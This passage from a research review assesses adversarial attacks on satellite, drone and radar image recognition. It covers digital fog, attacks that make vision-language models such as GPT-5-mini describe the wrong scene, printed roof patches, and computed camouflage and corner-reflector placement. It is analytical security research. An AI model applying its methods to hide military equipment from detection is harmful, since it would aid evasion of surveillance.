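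The adjustment that makes this difference is small. Each step changes the fog by at most one brightness level out of 255. The fog layer is 80 percent noise and 20 percent plain white, and it makes up 60 percent of the picture, so only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 percent of each step reaches the final image. Twenty steps can therefore shift a pixel by at most about 10 levels, ignoring the blur. This means the classifier is fooled mostly by a faint, pixel-by-pixel change of the ordinary kind, which the fog disguises.

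The fog in Zhuang and colleagues' attack looks plausible but exists only in the image file, although they call the attack physically plausible and a practical threat. Someone with a smoke generator can make haze, but can't set its brightness separately for every 30-centimetre pixel and hold it there until the satellite passes. The researchers ran no tests in real weather. The disguise might help an intruder who already has access to the images, because an analyst would be less suspicious of haze than of coloured noise. It would fail if weather records or another satellite's picture showed a clear sky. More crudely, if an agency automatically discards cloudy pictures, an intruder could add fake cloud to get a picture thrown out without fooling a classifier, at least until the agency orders another one.

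Both teams also tested whether their attacks transferred to models other than the ones used to design them. Zhuang and colleagues designed their fog on three surrogate models and tried it on five others, where it succeeded on 52 percent of UC Merced pictures and 84 percent of NWPU pictures. The best conventional attack succeeded on 51 and 76 percent, so the fog had a real advantage only on NWPU. Its small lead on UC Merced came from two older networks, AlexNet and VGG16, and it did worse than the best conventional attacks on the three newer ones. The comparison also slightly favours fog, since even random fog causes some errors. Ma and colleagues' clouds transferred 34 to 48 percent of the time on UC Merced and 43 to 70 percent on NWPU, depending on the surrogate.

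In both studies, the surrogate and target models were trained on the same dataset. The transfer rates therefore apply to an attacker who has the training images and lacks only the target's weights. An attacker with different images might succeed much less often.

Ordinary JPEG compression can also weaken these attacks. When Zhuang and colleagues saved their foggy pictures as medium-quality JPEGs, the attack's success rate against one network, ResNet50, fell from over 96 percent to 30 percent. The success rate of a standard gradient attack without fog fell to 22 percent.

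### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model answers questions about a picture in ordinary text, so an analyst could ask it to describe a scene instead of choosing a label from a fixed list. In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to alter a picture so that the model would describe a different one, the target image, chosen by the attacker. In one example, models given an altered picture of a residential area described parking lots and cars.

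The attacker has no access to the model under attack, so the program uses five versions of CLIP as surrogates. CLIP is a public model that turns a picture into lists of numbers, and pictures of similar things get similar lists. One list summarizes the whole picture and the others describe small pieces of it. Over 300 steps, the program changes the original picture to make its summary resemble that of the target image. It also selects the half of the pieces that matter most for this resemblance and makes their lists more like those of matching parts of the target image. No pixel changes by more than 16 levels out of 255. Against GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, the attack worked 50 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent when it matched only the summaries and 37 percent when it matched only the pieces.

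For the main test, Fu and colleagues made 500 pairs of images, each with one from UC Merced and one from another public dataset, SIRI-WHU. They altered each image in a pair to make models describe it as the other, then asked every model for a one-sentence description. Another language model compared the description of the altered image with that of the target image and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counted as a successful attack.

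| Model | Type | Success when altering UC Merced pictures | Success when altering SIRI-WHU pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | general, open | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | general, open | 73.2% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | general, open | 78.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | general, commercial | 50.0% | 70.6% |
| GeoChat | remote sensing | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| TeoChat | remote sensing | 70.8% | 72.6% |

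These figures are weak evidence that newer general-purpose models resist the attack better. GPT-5-mini did best in both directions, but in the second it beat TeoChat by only two percentage points. The attack fooled Qwen2.5-VL more often than the older LLaVA-1.5. Fu and colleagues list a second commercial model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, among those they tested, but their description results don't include it. GPT-5-mini dates from 2025, so the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

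A model that resists one attack can still be vulnerable to a stronger one. Fu and colleagues found that the best earlier method they tried succeeded against GPT-5-mini 30 percent of the time in one direction and 39 percent in the other. GeoThreat raised those rates to 50 and 71 percent, with the same limit on the size of the change.

Specialist training on overhead images didn't protect models much either. GeoChat and TeoChat did somewhat better than most of the open general models at describing scenes, but Fu and colleagues found them more vulnerable in a separate test where the models chose a label from a list.

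There are two reasons to be cautious about the success rates. First, a similarity of 0.5 is a fairly low threshold for success, and the average score for GPT-5-mini in the first direction was 0.50, up from 0.16 for unaltered pictures. Some of the successes were probably descriptions that only partly matched the target image. Second, LLaVA-1.5 uses a version of CLIP to process images, so the attacker's surrogates include a model closely related to one of its parts. This is still a black-box attack, but it is easier than attacking a model that shares nothing with the surrogates.

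### Hiding buildings

Most of these attacks would work on any kind of image. In *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery*, Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues (2023) set out to design attacks specifically for overhead images. They used SpaceNet, a public collection of satellite images with mapped building outlines. Their first classifier labelled 200-metre-square tiles of Rio de Janeiro by whether they contained a building, with 92 percent accuracy on 1,389 test tiles.

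Lanier and colleagues began with standard white-box attacks. The strongest version of projected gradient descent cut the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.90 to 0.33. But the results cover only 30 tiles, 20 with buildings and 10 without. They also don't state the unit they used to measure changes to the images. If they measured the changes after the usual rescaling of brightness values, as their description suggests, the strongest attack could change a pixel's brightness by more than 50 levels out of 255, over three times GeoThreat's limit.

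Projected gradient descent made the classifier miss 17 of the 20 tiles with buildings and report a building in one of the 10 empty tiles. At the same strength, the one-step gradient-sign attack made it report buildings in eight of the 10 empty tiles but miss none of the 20 with buildings, so that attack would be useless for hiding a barracks. This difference is not clear from the F1 score alone, which fell to 0.67 under the one-step attack and looks like a milder version of the damage from projected gradient descent.

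Lanier and colleagues designed one attack themselves, a backdoor meant to make the classifier overlook any building with a certain pattern on its roof. They put patches on some of the building-free tiles in the training data for a classifier of Shanghai, so that the model would learn to connect the patch with empty land. At test time, they put patches on buildings, using another model to trace the roofs so that each patch stayed within a building's outline, as a painted one would. They also kept patches away from water.

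The attacks barely worked. In the most successful of the eight, the classifier kept 89 percent of its normal accuracy on tiles with a patch, and in the other seven it kept 96 percent or more. The most successful attack altered only 1 percent of the training images. The same kind of patch in 10 percent of the images had almost no effect, so the result may have been luck. Lanier and colleagues suggest that the patches varied too much from tile to tile for the model to learn them. They also suspect that learning them was unnecessary, since the model could recognize an empty tile by its lack of buildings.

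They also trained separate classifiers on Rio, Shanghai and Las Vegas, and tested whether someone holding a classifier could work out which city it was trained on. The attacker runs images of each city through the model and picks the city with the lowest loss, because a model usually has lower loss on the data used to train it. This identified the correct city for all three classifiers. An opponent who steals a model might therefore learn roughly where its secret training images came from, although choosing among three very different cities is much easier than searching the whole world. Training on outlines of the images, without colour, prevented the identification in two of the three cases.

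### From test files to a working system

All of these experiments assume that the attacker can change the image file. The obstacle is getting that access, since computing the change can be quick. One of Czaja and colleagues' patterns took about ten minutes on a single graphics card in 2018. The cloud, fog and GeoThreat attacks need access repeatedly, because each picture gets its own change. But the attacker can then compute a fresh change on every satellite pass and doesn't need one pattern that works in all seasons.

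The attacker would also need to know how the software cuts the scene into tiles and resizes it. In the laboratory, the altered picture goes into the network at the intended size. In a working system, the tiles usually overlap, so a change may have to work in two tiles with different surroundings. The models in these experiments also label or describe a whole picture, while military systems mostly use object detectors. Tests of printed patches usually target object detectors.

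The test data are public and mostly balanced, with the same number of pictures in each class. UC Merced has 100 pictures of airplanes and 100 of golf courses, and every picture belongs to one of its 21 classes. A real search covers mostly empty ground, where false alarms easily outnumber true reports. The Rio classifier had a precision of 0.90 on its 30 tiles, but it reported buildings in two of the 10 empty ones. In a real search, that rate would overwhelm analysts with false alarms even without an attack. Thirty tiles are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but the amount by which an attack lowers a good score on a balanced test is still a poor guide to its effect on a system in use.

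Balanced tests also count every wrong label equally towards an attack's success rate. In Ma and colleagues' tests, every classifier they attacked labelled most of the altered baseball diamonds as golf courses. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests, altered images of scrubland were mostly labelled as forest. An opponent would gain little from the military equivalent of these errors, such as getting one type of bomber labelled as another.

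None of these studies showed the altered pictures to trained analysts. The researchers relied on their own judgement when they described changes as natural or hard to see, and GeoThreat used a language model to determine which attacks had succeeded. An analyst who opened the picture of houses would see that it wasn't a parking lot, but one who used the software to search for houses would probably never be shown it.

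## Field trials with printed and painted patterns

An opponent who cannot access the image files has to put a pattern on the ground for the camera to photograph. Researchers have tried this with printed paper on and around cars, photographed from heights of up to 400 feet (122 metres). Satellites fly hundreds of kilometres up, so these trials tested drone footage, and applying their results to satellite images requires some pixel calculations. The results conflict. In Australia, a sheet of paper on a car's roof greatly lowered a detector's confidence that the object was a car. In the Mojave Desert, RAND researchers found no video frame in which a printed patch worked as intended.

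### Cars seen from 40 and 60 metres

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, used a white-box attack to try to hide cars from YOLOv3, a 2018 object detector. They trained the detector on Cars Overhead With Context (COWC), a public collection of aerial photographs, on which it reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.50. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

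They printed two designs. One was a sheet of coated paper for the roof, 1.19 by 0.84 metres, which is the size of a large poster. The other consisted of three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, that lay on the ground around the car. A driver could simply park inside the strips without altering the car. A program computed both designs by solving:

minimize over P: max(s) + 0.01·NPS(P) + 2.5·TV(P)

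Here P is the patch and s is the list of objectness scores, which run from 0 to 1 and measure the detector's confidence that a box contains any object. The program lowered the highest score in the picture, so it always worked on the car detected with the most confidence. NPS, the non-printability score, penalizes colours that a printer can't reproduce. TV, total variation, penalizes sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels, which cameras tend to lose. The program pasted the patch into photographs of the same street or car park at about its true size. It also randomly varied the patch's angle, size, brightness and contrast so that the pattern would not depend on one exact view.

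On the side street, roof patches reduced two cars' average objectness scores to between 20 and 34 percent of normal, in sun and shade, parked and moving. Results in the car park varied much more, from 21 percent of normal for a blue car in the shade to 51 percent for a grey car in the sun and 75 percent for a white car in the sun. The strips, tested only on the side street, reduced the grey car's score to 43 percent of normal and the white car's to 75 percent.

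A lower score hides a car only if it falls below the detector's threshold. Du and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 when they prepared their images. Suppose the white car in the car park normally scored 0.9, as the cars in one of their pictures did. At 75 percent of that, its score would average about 0.67, and the detector would still usually report it. The grey car's score would average about 0.46, so the detector might report it in some frames and miss it in others.

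The researchers also did not print a random pattern as a control. In digital tests, random patterns the same size as the roof patch lowered scores by 29 percent on the side street and 51 percent in the car park, partly just by covering the roof. The printed patches in the car park did no better on the grey and white cars than random patterns had done there in the digital tests, though the digital and physical measures average the scores in slightly different ways. The side street results are much stronger, because random patterns had less effect there. They are good evidence that a poster on a roof can work from 40 metres when the attacker has the detector's weights and has photographed that street beforehand.

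The trial covered only sunny and shaded conditions. The digital tests used software to add snow, rain, fog and autumn leaves, and with these the roof patch's reduction on the side street fell from 71 percent to 62 percent.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, ran new digital tests with the same kind of detector, the same street and the same patch sizes as Du and colleagues. They credit their table of field results to Du and colleagues, and the values are identical, so the two papers together provide only one field trial. Strips around the car worked better than the roof patch in both papers' digital tests, but the roof patch worked better in the field. Woo and Lee suggest that strips work only if they lie in exactly the right place relative to the car, while a roof patch moves with it.

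One test varied how much weight the program gave to smoothness when designing the strips. At the standard weight of 2.5, the strips lowered scores by 79 percent. At a weight of 40, the strips were nearly one colour but still lowered scores by 47 percent, compared with 21 percent for random strips. Much of the effect may therefore come from placing the right plain colour next to a car, which would require paint but no fine printing.

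Simulated weather alone also reduced the detector's mAP on cars without patches from 0.56 to 0.34. Both teams concluded that designing patches with simulated weather brings no benefit, because patches designed that way reduced objectness less. Woo and Lee's mAP figures suggest that it does help. In clear conditions, for example, the detector's mAP was 0.05 with strips designed using simulated weather and 0.07 with strips designed without it.

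### More room on an aircraft

An aircraft has room for a pattern several metres across, whereas a car's roof fits little more than a poster. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, designed patches to hide aircraft from ten detectors. They placed each patch either on the middle of the aircraft or on the ground beside it, and scaled it to the aircraft's size.

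In white-box digital tests, the effect of a patch depended heavily on the detector. A patch on the aircraft reduced the average precision of YOLOv2, an old detector, to 6 percent of its value on unaltered pictures. Five versions of the newer YOLOv5 kept between 64 and 84 percent of theirs, and Swin Transformer, which has a different kind of network, kept 74 percent. Patches beside the aircraft were less effective against YOLOv2 but more effective against the newer designs, leaving the YOLOv5 versions with 39 to 63 percent and Swin Transformer with 58 percent.

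Lian and colleagues tested random noise on the aircraft, which left the detectors with 76 to 97 percent. They didn't test it beside the aircraft because a patch on the ground doesn't cover anything. But Du and colleagues' random strips didn't cover anything either, and they still lowered scores by 22 percent. Some of the effect of patches beside aircraft may therefore come from clutter of any kind.

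The patches beside aircraft also transferred well between detectors. Patches designed on the other nine detectors reduced Swin Transformer to between 58 and 69 percent, compared with 58 percent for the patch designed on Swin Transformer itself. But as in the cloud and fog tests, all the detectors were trained on the same public dataset, in this case DOTA. The program designed the patches on pictures from another dataset, RSOD, so even its white-box attacks did not need the detector's training images.

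Lian and colleagues describe their physical experiments as "proportionally scaled". A scaled-down test can keep the patch and aircraft in proportion, but it leaves out the haze between the ground and a satellite, the satellite's optics and the work of producing a very large pattern. Judged only by pixel count, though, aircraft seem much better suited to patches than cars. A patch a fifth as wide as a 35-metre aircraft would measure 7 metres, or about 23 pixels at 0.3 metres per pixel, while the poster on the car roof would cover about four pixels by three.

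### RAND's Jeep in the Mojave

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the full account of RAND's drone trial. The researchers drove a Jeep Wrangler around a desert property in Kern County, California, while a hired photographer followed it with a drone. He recorded 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet, with some climbs, descents and swoops towards the vehicle. Bright sun caused glare, the Jeep threw up dust, and trees sometimes hid part of it.

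The researchers used four versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector. One was trained only on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs. The others were trained further on overhead images: satellite images from xView (a public dataset with 60 object classes), aerial images from COWC, or drone images of a Humvee in the California desert. The researchers designed two square patches for each detector, 160 and 320 pixels wide, using white-box access to the detector's internals. They computed each patch by raising the detector's total loss, usually over 150,000 steps.

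The digital tests show the larger patches' effect on each detector's mAP, with the effect on recall in brackets. The random patches show how much simply covering part of the picture lowers these scores.

| Extra training | No patch | Random patch | Optimized patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| xView | 0.05 (0.12) | 0.03 (0.07) | 0.02 (0.03) |
| COWC | 0.45 (0.62) | 0.27 (0.38) | 0.00 (0.01) |
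| Humvee | 0.71 (0.77) | 0.71 (0.76) | 0.02 (0.73) |

The COWC detector's mAP fell from 0.45 to 0.00, and its recall collapsed too, so it missed the cars. The Humvee detector's mAP fell almost as far, but its recall barely changed. It still drew a box around the Humvee in most pictures, perhaps with a low confidence score, and added many false boxes on and around the patch. That might help an opponent waste analysts' time, but it would not reliably hide a Humvee.

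The xView detector is the only one of the four trained on satellite images, but it detected objects too poorly to be a useful target. Its mAP was 0.05 even without an attack. Hartnett and colleagues compare this with about 0.22 for the baseline model that the organizers of the xView competition released and 0.28 for the winner.

For the field trial, the team printed patches on various kinds of paper and fabric, the largest 4 feet (1.22 metres) square. They attached some to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They ran all four detectors on every image that contained a printed patch. A working patch should have attracted false detections to itself and suppressed real ones nearby. The team saw neither effect in any frame.

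The researchers then checked their own work for a mistake. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches did produce false detections, so the printing had not ruined the patterns. Patches pasted digitally into the desert pictures also worked, so the desert was not the problem. But when the team photographed the Jeep with several patches attached, the detector detected nothing on the patches. The researchers suspected that the change in scale and light was the cause.

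The companion report by Zhang and colleagues describes the patches as slightly more effective. It says that they stopped the detectors from locating the Jeep correctly until the drone rose above about 100 feet. In its example pictures, two detectors mark the Jeep as two objects. The two accounts are compatible if a misplaced box counts as an effect but not as the intended one. Marking the Jeep twice does not hide it, because an analyst who opens either box will see it. Neither account says how many frames contained this error or how often it occurred without a patch, though Zhang and colleagues include a comparison picture in which the Jeep has no patch and gets a single correct box. The close-range effect may be real, but the published evidence for it is a handful of pictures.

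### Why the trials disagree

| Study | Camera height | Pattern | Detector | Weather | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 40 m and 60 m | Roof sheet, 1.19 × 0.84 m; ground strips, 3.2 × 0.2 m | YOLOv3 | Sun and shade; the rest simulated | Scores fell to 20–75% of normal |
| Lian and colleagues | Scaled-down physical tests | Patches on and beside aircraft | Ten detectors | Changes of light simulated | Digital precision fell to 6–84% of normal |
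| Hartnett and colleagues | Mostly 122 m | Up to 1.22 × 1.22 m | Four versions of Faster R-CNN | Bright sun, glare and dust | No frame worked as intended |
| Woo and Lee | No new field trial | Same sizes as Du and colleagues | YOLOv3 | Simulated | Digital scores fell to 14–46% of normal |

The most likely reason for the disagreement is scale. Pixels in the xView pictures are 0.3 metres wide, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents an object 48 metres wide, about the width of the largest square that Czaja and colleagues pasted into their satellite pictures. RAND printed the pattern 1.22 metres wide, about 40 times too small in each direction. In an image with 0.3-metre pixels, the printed patch would fill about 4 by 4 pixels, or 16 pixels instead of the 25,600 that the program had designed.

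The drone video was sharper than that, but probably not sharp enough. Hartnett and colleagues don't give its ground sample distance, but a wide lens at 400 feet could plausibly capture 180 metres of ground in a frame 1,920 pixels wide. Each pixel would then be about 9 centimetres across, and the patch would be about 13 pixels wide, which is still 12 times too small.

The patches could not tolerate such a large change of scale. In one digital example, shrinking a patch to 89.5 percent of its size eliminated its effect, as did shrinking the background instead. The researchers had designed one of the xView patches to cope with random changes of scale between half and double. It worked no better in the desert, but a factor of 12 or 40 is far outside that range. Du and colleagues avoided the problem because they trained their patch at roughly the size it would have on a real roof.

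This also weakens Zhang and colleagues' estimate that an opponent would need patterns at least the size of football fields. A 48-metre square covers a bit less than half of an American football field and a 96-metre square nearly two, so the estimate fits patches like RAND's, which are much larger than the vehicle. A patch designed to fit on a car's roof can be much smaller. Du and colleagues say that their photographs resembled the detector's training images, which have 15-centimetre pixels. If the cars appeared at that scale, the roof patch was only about eight pixels by six and still worked on the side street. It is unknown whether a patch of four pixels by three would also work.

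The two teams also optimized their patches for different goals. Du and colleagues lowered the objectness scores of cars, which directly hides them. RAND increased the detector's total loss, which rises with false detections as well as missed vehicles, and this probably explains the Humvee result. Du and colleagues also photographed the streets where they would test their patches, from the same heights, while RAND designed its patches on other people's images and tested them in a desert. Du and colleagues' approach is more realistic in this respect, because an opponent can photograph its own air base as often as it likes. Both teams designed their patches assuming full knowledge of the detector, which is less realistic.

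RAND's result is therefore decent evidence that an attacker can't take a pattern from a digital experiment, print it at a convenient size and expect it to work. It is much weaker evidence about an attacker who designs for the right scale from the start. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited resources, tried one attack method and used only one to eight hours of computing time on each detector. They still suspect that a better-funded team would find it very hard to make patches that work in a wide range of conditions.

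### Patterns that someone could really apply

Most of these patches have thousands of small cells in almost any colour, which makes them awkward to reproduce on a curved vehicle that must remain drivable. In *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Vehicle Detection in Synthetic Overhead Imagery*, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024), from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Lab, measured how much less effective an attack becomes when it is kept within practical limits. They worked entirely in simulation, with each pixel covering 12.5 centimetres.

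The researchers let a program cover whole vehicles with a pattern, within three limits. The pattern had to leave the windows clear and consist of blocks about 15 centimetres square, which a crew could paint or stick on. It could use only five colours, either ones the program chose or fixed ones taken from the surrounding landscape. In other runs, the program could attach shapes to the vehicle, the same on both sides to keep its weight balanced.

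The score is the share of previously detected vehicles that the detector missed with the camouflage present, minus any it newly found. The program used a simple renderer to design the camouflage, and the researchers tested the camouflage in that renderer and in a more realistic one.

| Camouflage | Simple renderer | Realistic renderer |
|---|---|---|
| Any pattern | 96% | 70% |
| Blocks | 95% | 64% |
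| Blocks, clear windows | 73% | 41% |
| Blocks, clear windows, five fixed colours | 13% | 45% |
| Random blocks in five fixed colours | 3% | 20% |
| Added shapes only | 90% | 79% |
| Blocks in five fixed colours, plus shapes | 87–89% | 76–78% |

Using large blocks barely weakened the attack. Leaving the windows clear weakened it a lot, though this may matter less to an army, since a tank or a missile canister has hardly any glass. The effect of fixed colours is hard to judge. In the simple renderer they nearly ruined the attack, but in the realistic one the most restricted pattern did slightly better than the version with free colours and clear windows. It hid 45 percent of vehicles, while random blocks in the same fixed colours hid 20 percent, even though they covered the windows too. A soldier who paints a computed pattern in five colours might therefore hide about twice as many vehicles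 as one who paints at random.

Shapes were more effective than restricted paint. When the program combined the two, it could extend the vehicle outwards by up to a fifth of its width, or about 36 centimetres on a car 1.8 metres wide. With shapes alone, it needed up to two fifths. But the combined designs ignored the rule about windows. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues also rate large additions as expensive and hard to drive with, though an army might mind this less for a launcher that is parked most of the time.

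All of these figures come from white-box attacks on fairly weak detectors. The detectors were trained on computer-generated images and reached an average precision of 50 to 63 percent on real ones, while versions trained on real images scored above 80. The pixels were also finer than a commercial satellite's. At 0.3 metres per pixel, four of the 15-centimetre blocks would blend into one pixel, so a pattern meant for satellites would need blocks at least twice as wide. A car has room for only about 15 by 6 of those. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues consider the roof patches of Du and colleagues too small to be effective even at 12.5 centimetres per pixel, but they didn't test them.

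### How long a pattern has to keep working

Zhang and colleagues argue that even if a pattern fooled the detector 99 percent of the time, the detector would still identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video. Such a pattern fails on average in one frame out of 100, and at 30 frames a second, 100 frames last 3.3 seconds.

This assumes, as a note in the report states, that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. In real video they are strongly correlated, because two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show nearly the same scene. If the detector misses the vehicle in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. If, for illustration, the view changed enough to give the detector an independent chance only every 10 seconds, the average wait would be 100 × 10 = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. That is 300 times longer than 3.3 seconds, though it may still be too short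 for a vehicle that a drone follows all afternoon.

Satellites photograph a vehicle far less often. At an assumed four passes a day, with independent errors, the average of 100 looks before detection would take 25 days, though half of all such vehicles would be found within about 17 days and a few would go undetected for months. If cloud spoiled half the passes, the average would rise to 50 days. Without cloud, a pattern that worked 90 percent of the time would last an average of 10 passes, or two and a half days.

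Having more launchers also makes it harder for the opponent to keep them all hidden. Ten launchers with equally good patterns give the detector 40 chances a day, so it would find the first after two and a half days on average, even if the patterns worked 99 percent of the time. Failures on satellite passes would probably cluster too, since some satellites return at about the same local time each day. The 3.3-second figure is a good reason to doubt that a pattern can hide a moving vehicle from a drone, but it has little to do with hiding a parked aircraft from a satellite.

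### What a trial from orbit would need

A convincing test would start with a detector that reliably finds the chosen object in satellite images, since an attack on a detector with an mAP of 0.05 proves nothing. It would use a large, stationary object, such as a retired aircraft, with a pattern painted or printed at full size and designed for the satellite's actual resolution. The designers would need to test the pattern both on their own detectors and on ones they had no access to when designing it.

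Trials should also include three controls beside the patterned aircraft: a bare one, one with a random pattern in the same colours and one under a plain tarpaulin. The existing trials lack printed random patterns and ordinary camouflage for comparison, so they can't show whether an opponent gains anything by computing the pattern. Trained analysts should look at the pictures too, because a pattern that hides an aircraft from software might make it more obvious to a person.

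The trial would also have to run for a long time. To show with 95 percent confidence that a pattern works at least 99 percent of the time, the researchers would need about 300 independent, clear images with no detections, because 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. At four passes a day, that would take 75 cloudless days. Showing that it works at least 90 percent of the time would take only 29 images, or about a week. Either way, the trial should run through several seasons to include low sun, snow and faded paint.

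These field trials don't require a spy satellite, but university teams lack the detectors that armed forces use. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon reproduce published attacks, in simulation or physically, to find out which ones matter in operations. The Pentagon could run such a trial against its own models without publishing the result.

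## Attacks on radar images

The printed patterns in the field trials would not have worked against a radar satellite, which doesn't record colour. An opponent has to change the echoes to change a radar image, using either metal reflectors or a transmitter. Researchers have simulated both methods, often with high success rates. But in *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) found no published flight test of such an attack on a system that recognizes targets in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images.

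### How a radar image forms

A SAR satellite sends out a pulse, records the echoes, moves on a little and repeats this many times. The delay of each echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. The smallest difference in distance that the radar can resolve is c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the width of the frequency band it uses. For a band 591 megahertz wide, this is about 25 centimetres, however far away the radar is.

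Delay alone can't separate two objects at the same distance, so the software also uses the radar's movement. As the radar passes an object, the distance between them shrinks and then grows, which shifts the peaks and troughs of the returning wave. At 9.6 gigahertz, the wave is about 3 centimetres long. Because it travels to the object and back, a change of 1.5 centimetres in distance shifts the echo by a full cycle. Objects at different points along the flight path produce this pattern at different times, and the software uses the timing to locate each one.

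A smooth, flat surface such as a road reflects most of the pulse away from the radar, so it looks dark. Metal surfaces that meet at right angles reflect the pulse straight back, so vehicles and buildings usually look bright. Only the side facing the radar returns a strong echo. A tank therefore appears as a cluster of bright spots that changes with the viewing angle, with a dark shadow behind it. Grainy noise called speckle covers the whole image.

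Laypeople read radar images badly because a tank appears in them as spots that don't look like a tank. Zhang and colleagues at RAND think a trained analyst could tell ten types of military vehicle apart in radar images but a layperson probably couldn't. They say the need for this training makes it tempting to automate the work. The number of images is also growing. Lemeire and colleagues count 48 radar satellites run by the company ICEYE and seven by another company, Capella Space, in mid-2025. An armed force that automates because it lacks radar analysts will also have few people who can tell when the software is wrong.

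### Changing the echo

Ordinary paint barely changes a radar echo, so an attacker would have to alter properties such as the surface's roughness and how much of the pulse it scatters, according to *SAR-PATT* (2024), a study from Central South University in China. Radar-absorbing paint can reduce the echo, but Zhang and colleagues consider it too expensive for most objects on the ground.

An opponent can add an echo more cheaply with a corner reflector, which is three metal plates joined at right angles, like the corner of a box. A radar pulse that enters it bounces between the plates and goes back the way it came. Zhang and colleagues put the radar cross-section of a reflector one foot (30 centimetres) wide at 500 square metres, so its echo is as strong as that of a metal sphere about 25 metres across. Each reflector covers about a quarter of the compass, so an opponent who doesn't know where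 the radar will be needs about four.

A transmitter can, for example, record the radar's pulse, alter it and send it back so that a false object appears in the image. But it needs power, and its operator has to know the radar's position and a good deal about its signal.

### RAND's simulated reflectors

Most studies of these attacks use MSTAR, a collection of radar images that two US military research agencies produced in the 1990s. It shows, from all sides, ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armoured carriers, a lorry and a bulldozer. The radar was about 5 kilometres away, far closer than any satellite. Neural networks often label over 99 percent of the test images correctly, but the test is easier than that figure suggests, because all the images of a given vehicle at a given site show the same background, which could reveal the vehicle's type. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) argues that radar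 classifiers rely too much on the background.

MSTAR images are cut-outs with the vehicle in the middle, so researchers can't use them to test whether a detector finds vehicles in a larger scene. Zhang and colleagues therefore used MSTAR in Context, a version with the cut-outs pasted onto larger radar backgrounds. They trained RetinaNet, a standard object detector, to find each vehicle and identify its type. Then they calculated the echo of a one-foot reflector and added it to the images. The table gives the detector's mAP on a scale from 0 to 100.

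| Test images | mAP |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57 |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32 |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57 |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle, after retraining with reflectors | 56 |

The random reflectors had no effect, presumably because few landed near a vehicle. The lack of effect also suggests that the detector rarely mistook a bare reflector for a vehicle with much confidence, so a reflector alone might make a poor decoy. For a few scenes, the team searched for the best positions for three reflectors and found that they degraded detection most when grouped around a single vehicle.

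Retraining restored almost all the lost accuracy, but only against a reflector of one size in one place. If most of the vehicles in the new training images had a bright dot at the centre, the detector may simply have learned to look for the dot. An opponent could then move the reflector to one end of the vehicle, or put other reflectors in empty fields as decoys.

The fall from 57 to 32 doesn't show how many vehicles the reflectors hid, either. The detector had to name the type of vehicle, so it would lose points for finding a T-72 tank and calling it a T-62. The edges of the pasted cut-outs could also help the detector find a vehicle, with or without a reflector. Zhang and colleagues calculated the reflectors' echo for a Ku-band radar, but the MSTAR radar used the lower-frequency X band, so the reflectors may have been too bright or too dim relative to the vehicles.

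Zhang and colleagues didn't test larger reflectors or other image resolutions, and they ran no field trial. Size could matter a lot, because a reflector's peak echo grows with the fourth power of its width, so doubling the width makes the echo 16 times as strong. They expect that a large enough reflector could obscure a whole scene, which retraining would not fix.

### Reflectors in calculated positions

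Lemeire and colleagues, whose work the US Air Force helped to fund, used a program to decide where four 30-centimetre reflectors should go on and around a vehicle and which way they should face. It solves, in simplified form:

maximize over Θ: (1/N)·Σₙ L(Iₙ + Rₙ(Θ), y)

Here Θ is the list of positions and angles, Iₙ is the real MSTAR image of the vehicle from the n-th direction, and Rₙ is a simulated radar image of the reflectors from the same direction. To produce Rₙ, the program calculates how the pulse bounces between the plates, then processes the simulated echoes like real ones. L is the loss measured against the correct label, y. Because the program averages over N directions, it favours arrangements that work wherever the radar flies, much as Czaja and colleagues' program favoured patterns that worked on several dates.

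The white-box attack targeted AConvNet, a classifier designed for radar images. Calculated arrangements of four reflectors made it mislabel 69 percent of the images that it had previously labelled correctly, compared with 7 percent for four reflectors in random positions. The rate was 41 percent with three calculated reflectors and 82 percent with eight. Arrangements designed on AConvNet also fooled another classifier, AlexNet, 77 percent of the time, but those designed on other classifiers generally transferred less well. All the classifiers were trained on MSTAR.

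The vehicle images are real measurements, but the reflectors' echoes and the combined images are simulated. The formula for the echoes builds on one that agreed closely with measurements in earlier work. MSTAR records brightness on an arbitrary scale, so the researchers had to choose the reflector's peak brightness, which they set at half that of a typical vehicle's brightest pixel. Zhang and colleagues thought a reflector of about this size could obscure nearby objects, so a real one might be much brighter than the simulated one. The simulation also ignores shadows, so a reflector can appear in the image even where a turret would block it.

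An MSTAR classifier has no label for an empty scene, so every wrong label in this experiment named another vehicle. An opponent might benefit if a howitzer is labelled as a bulldozer, but gains little if one armoured carrier is mistaken for another. The results show that calculated reflectors can confuse a classifier, but they don't show that reflectors can hide a vehicle from a detector.

### Altered surfaces and transmitters

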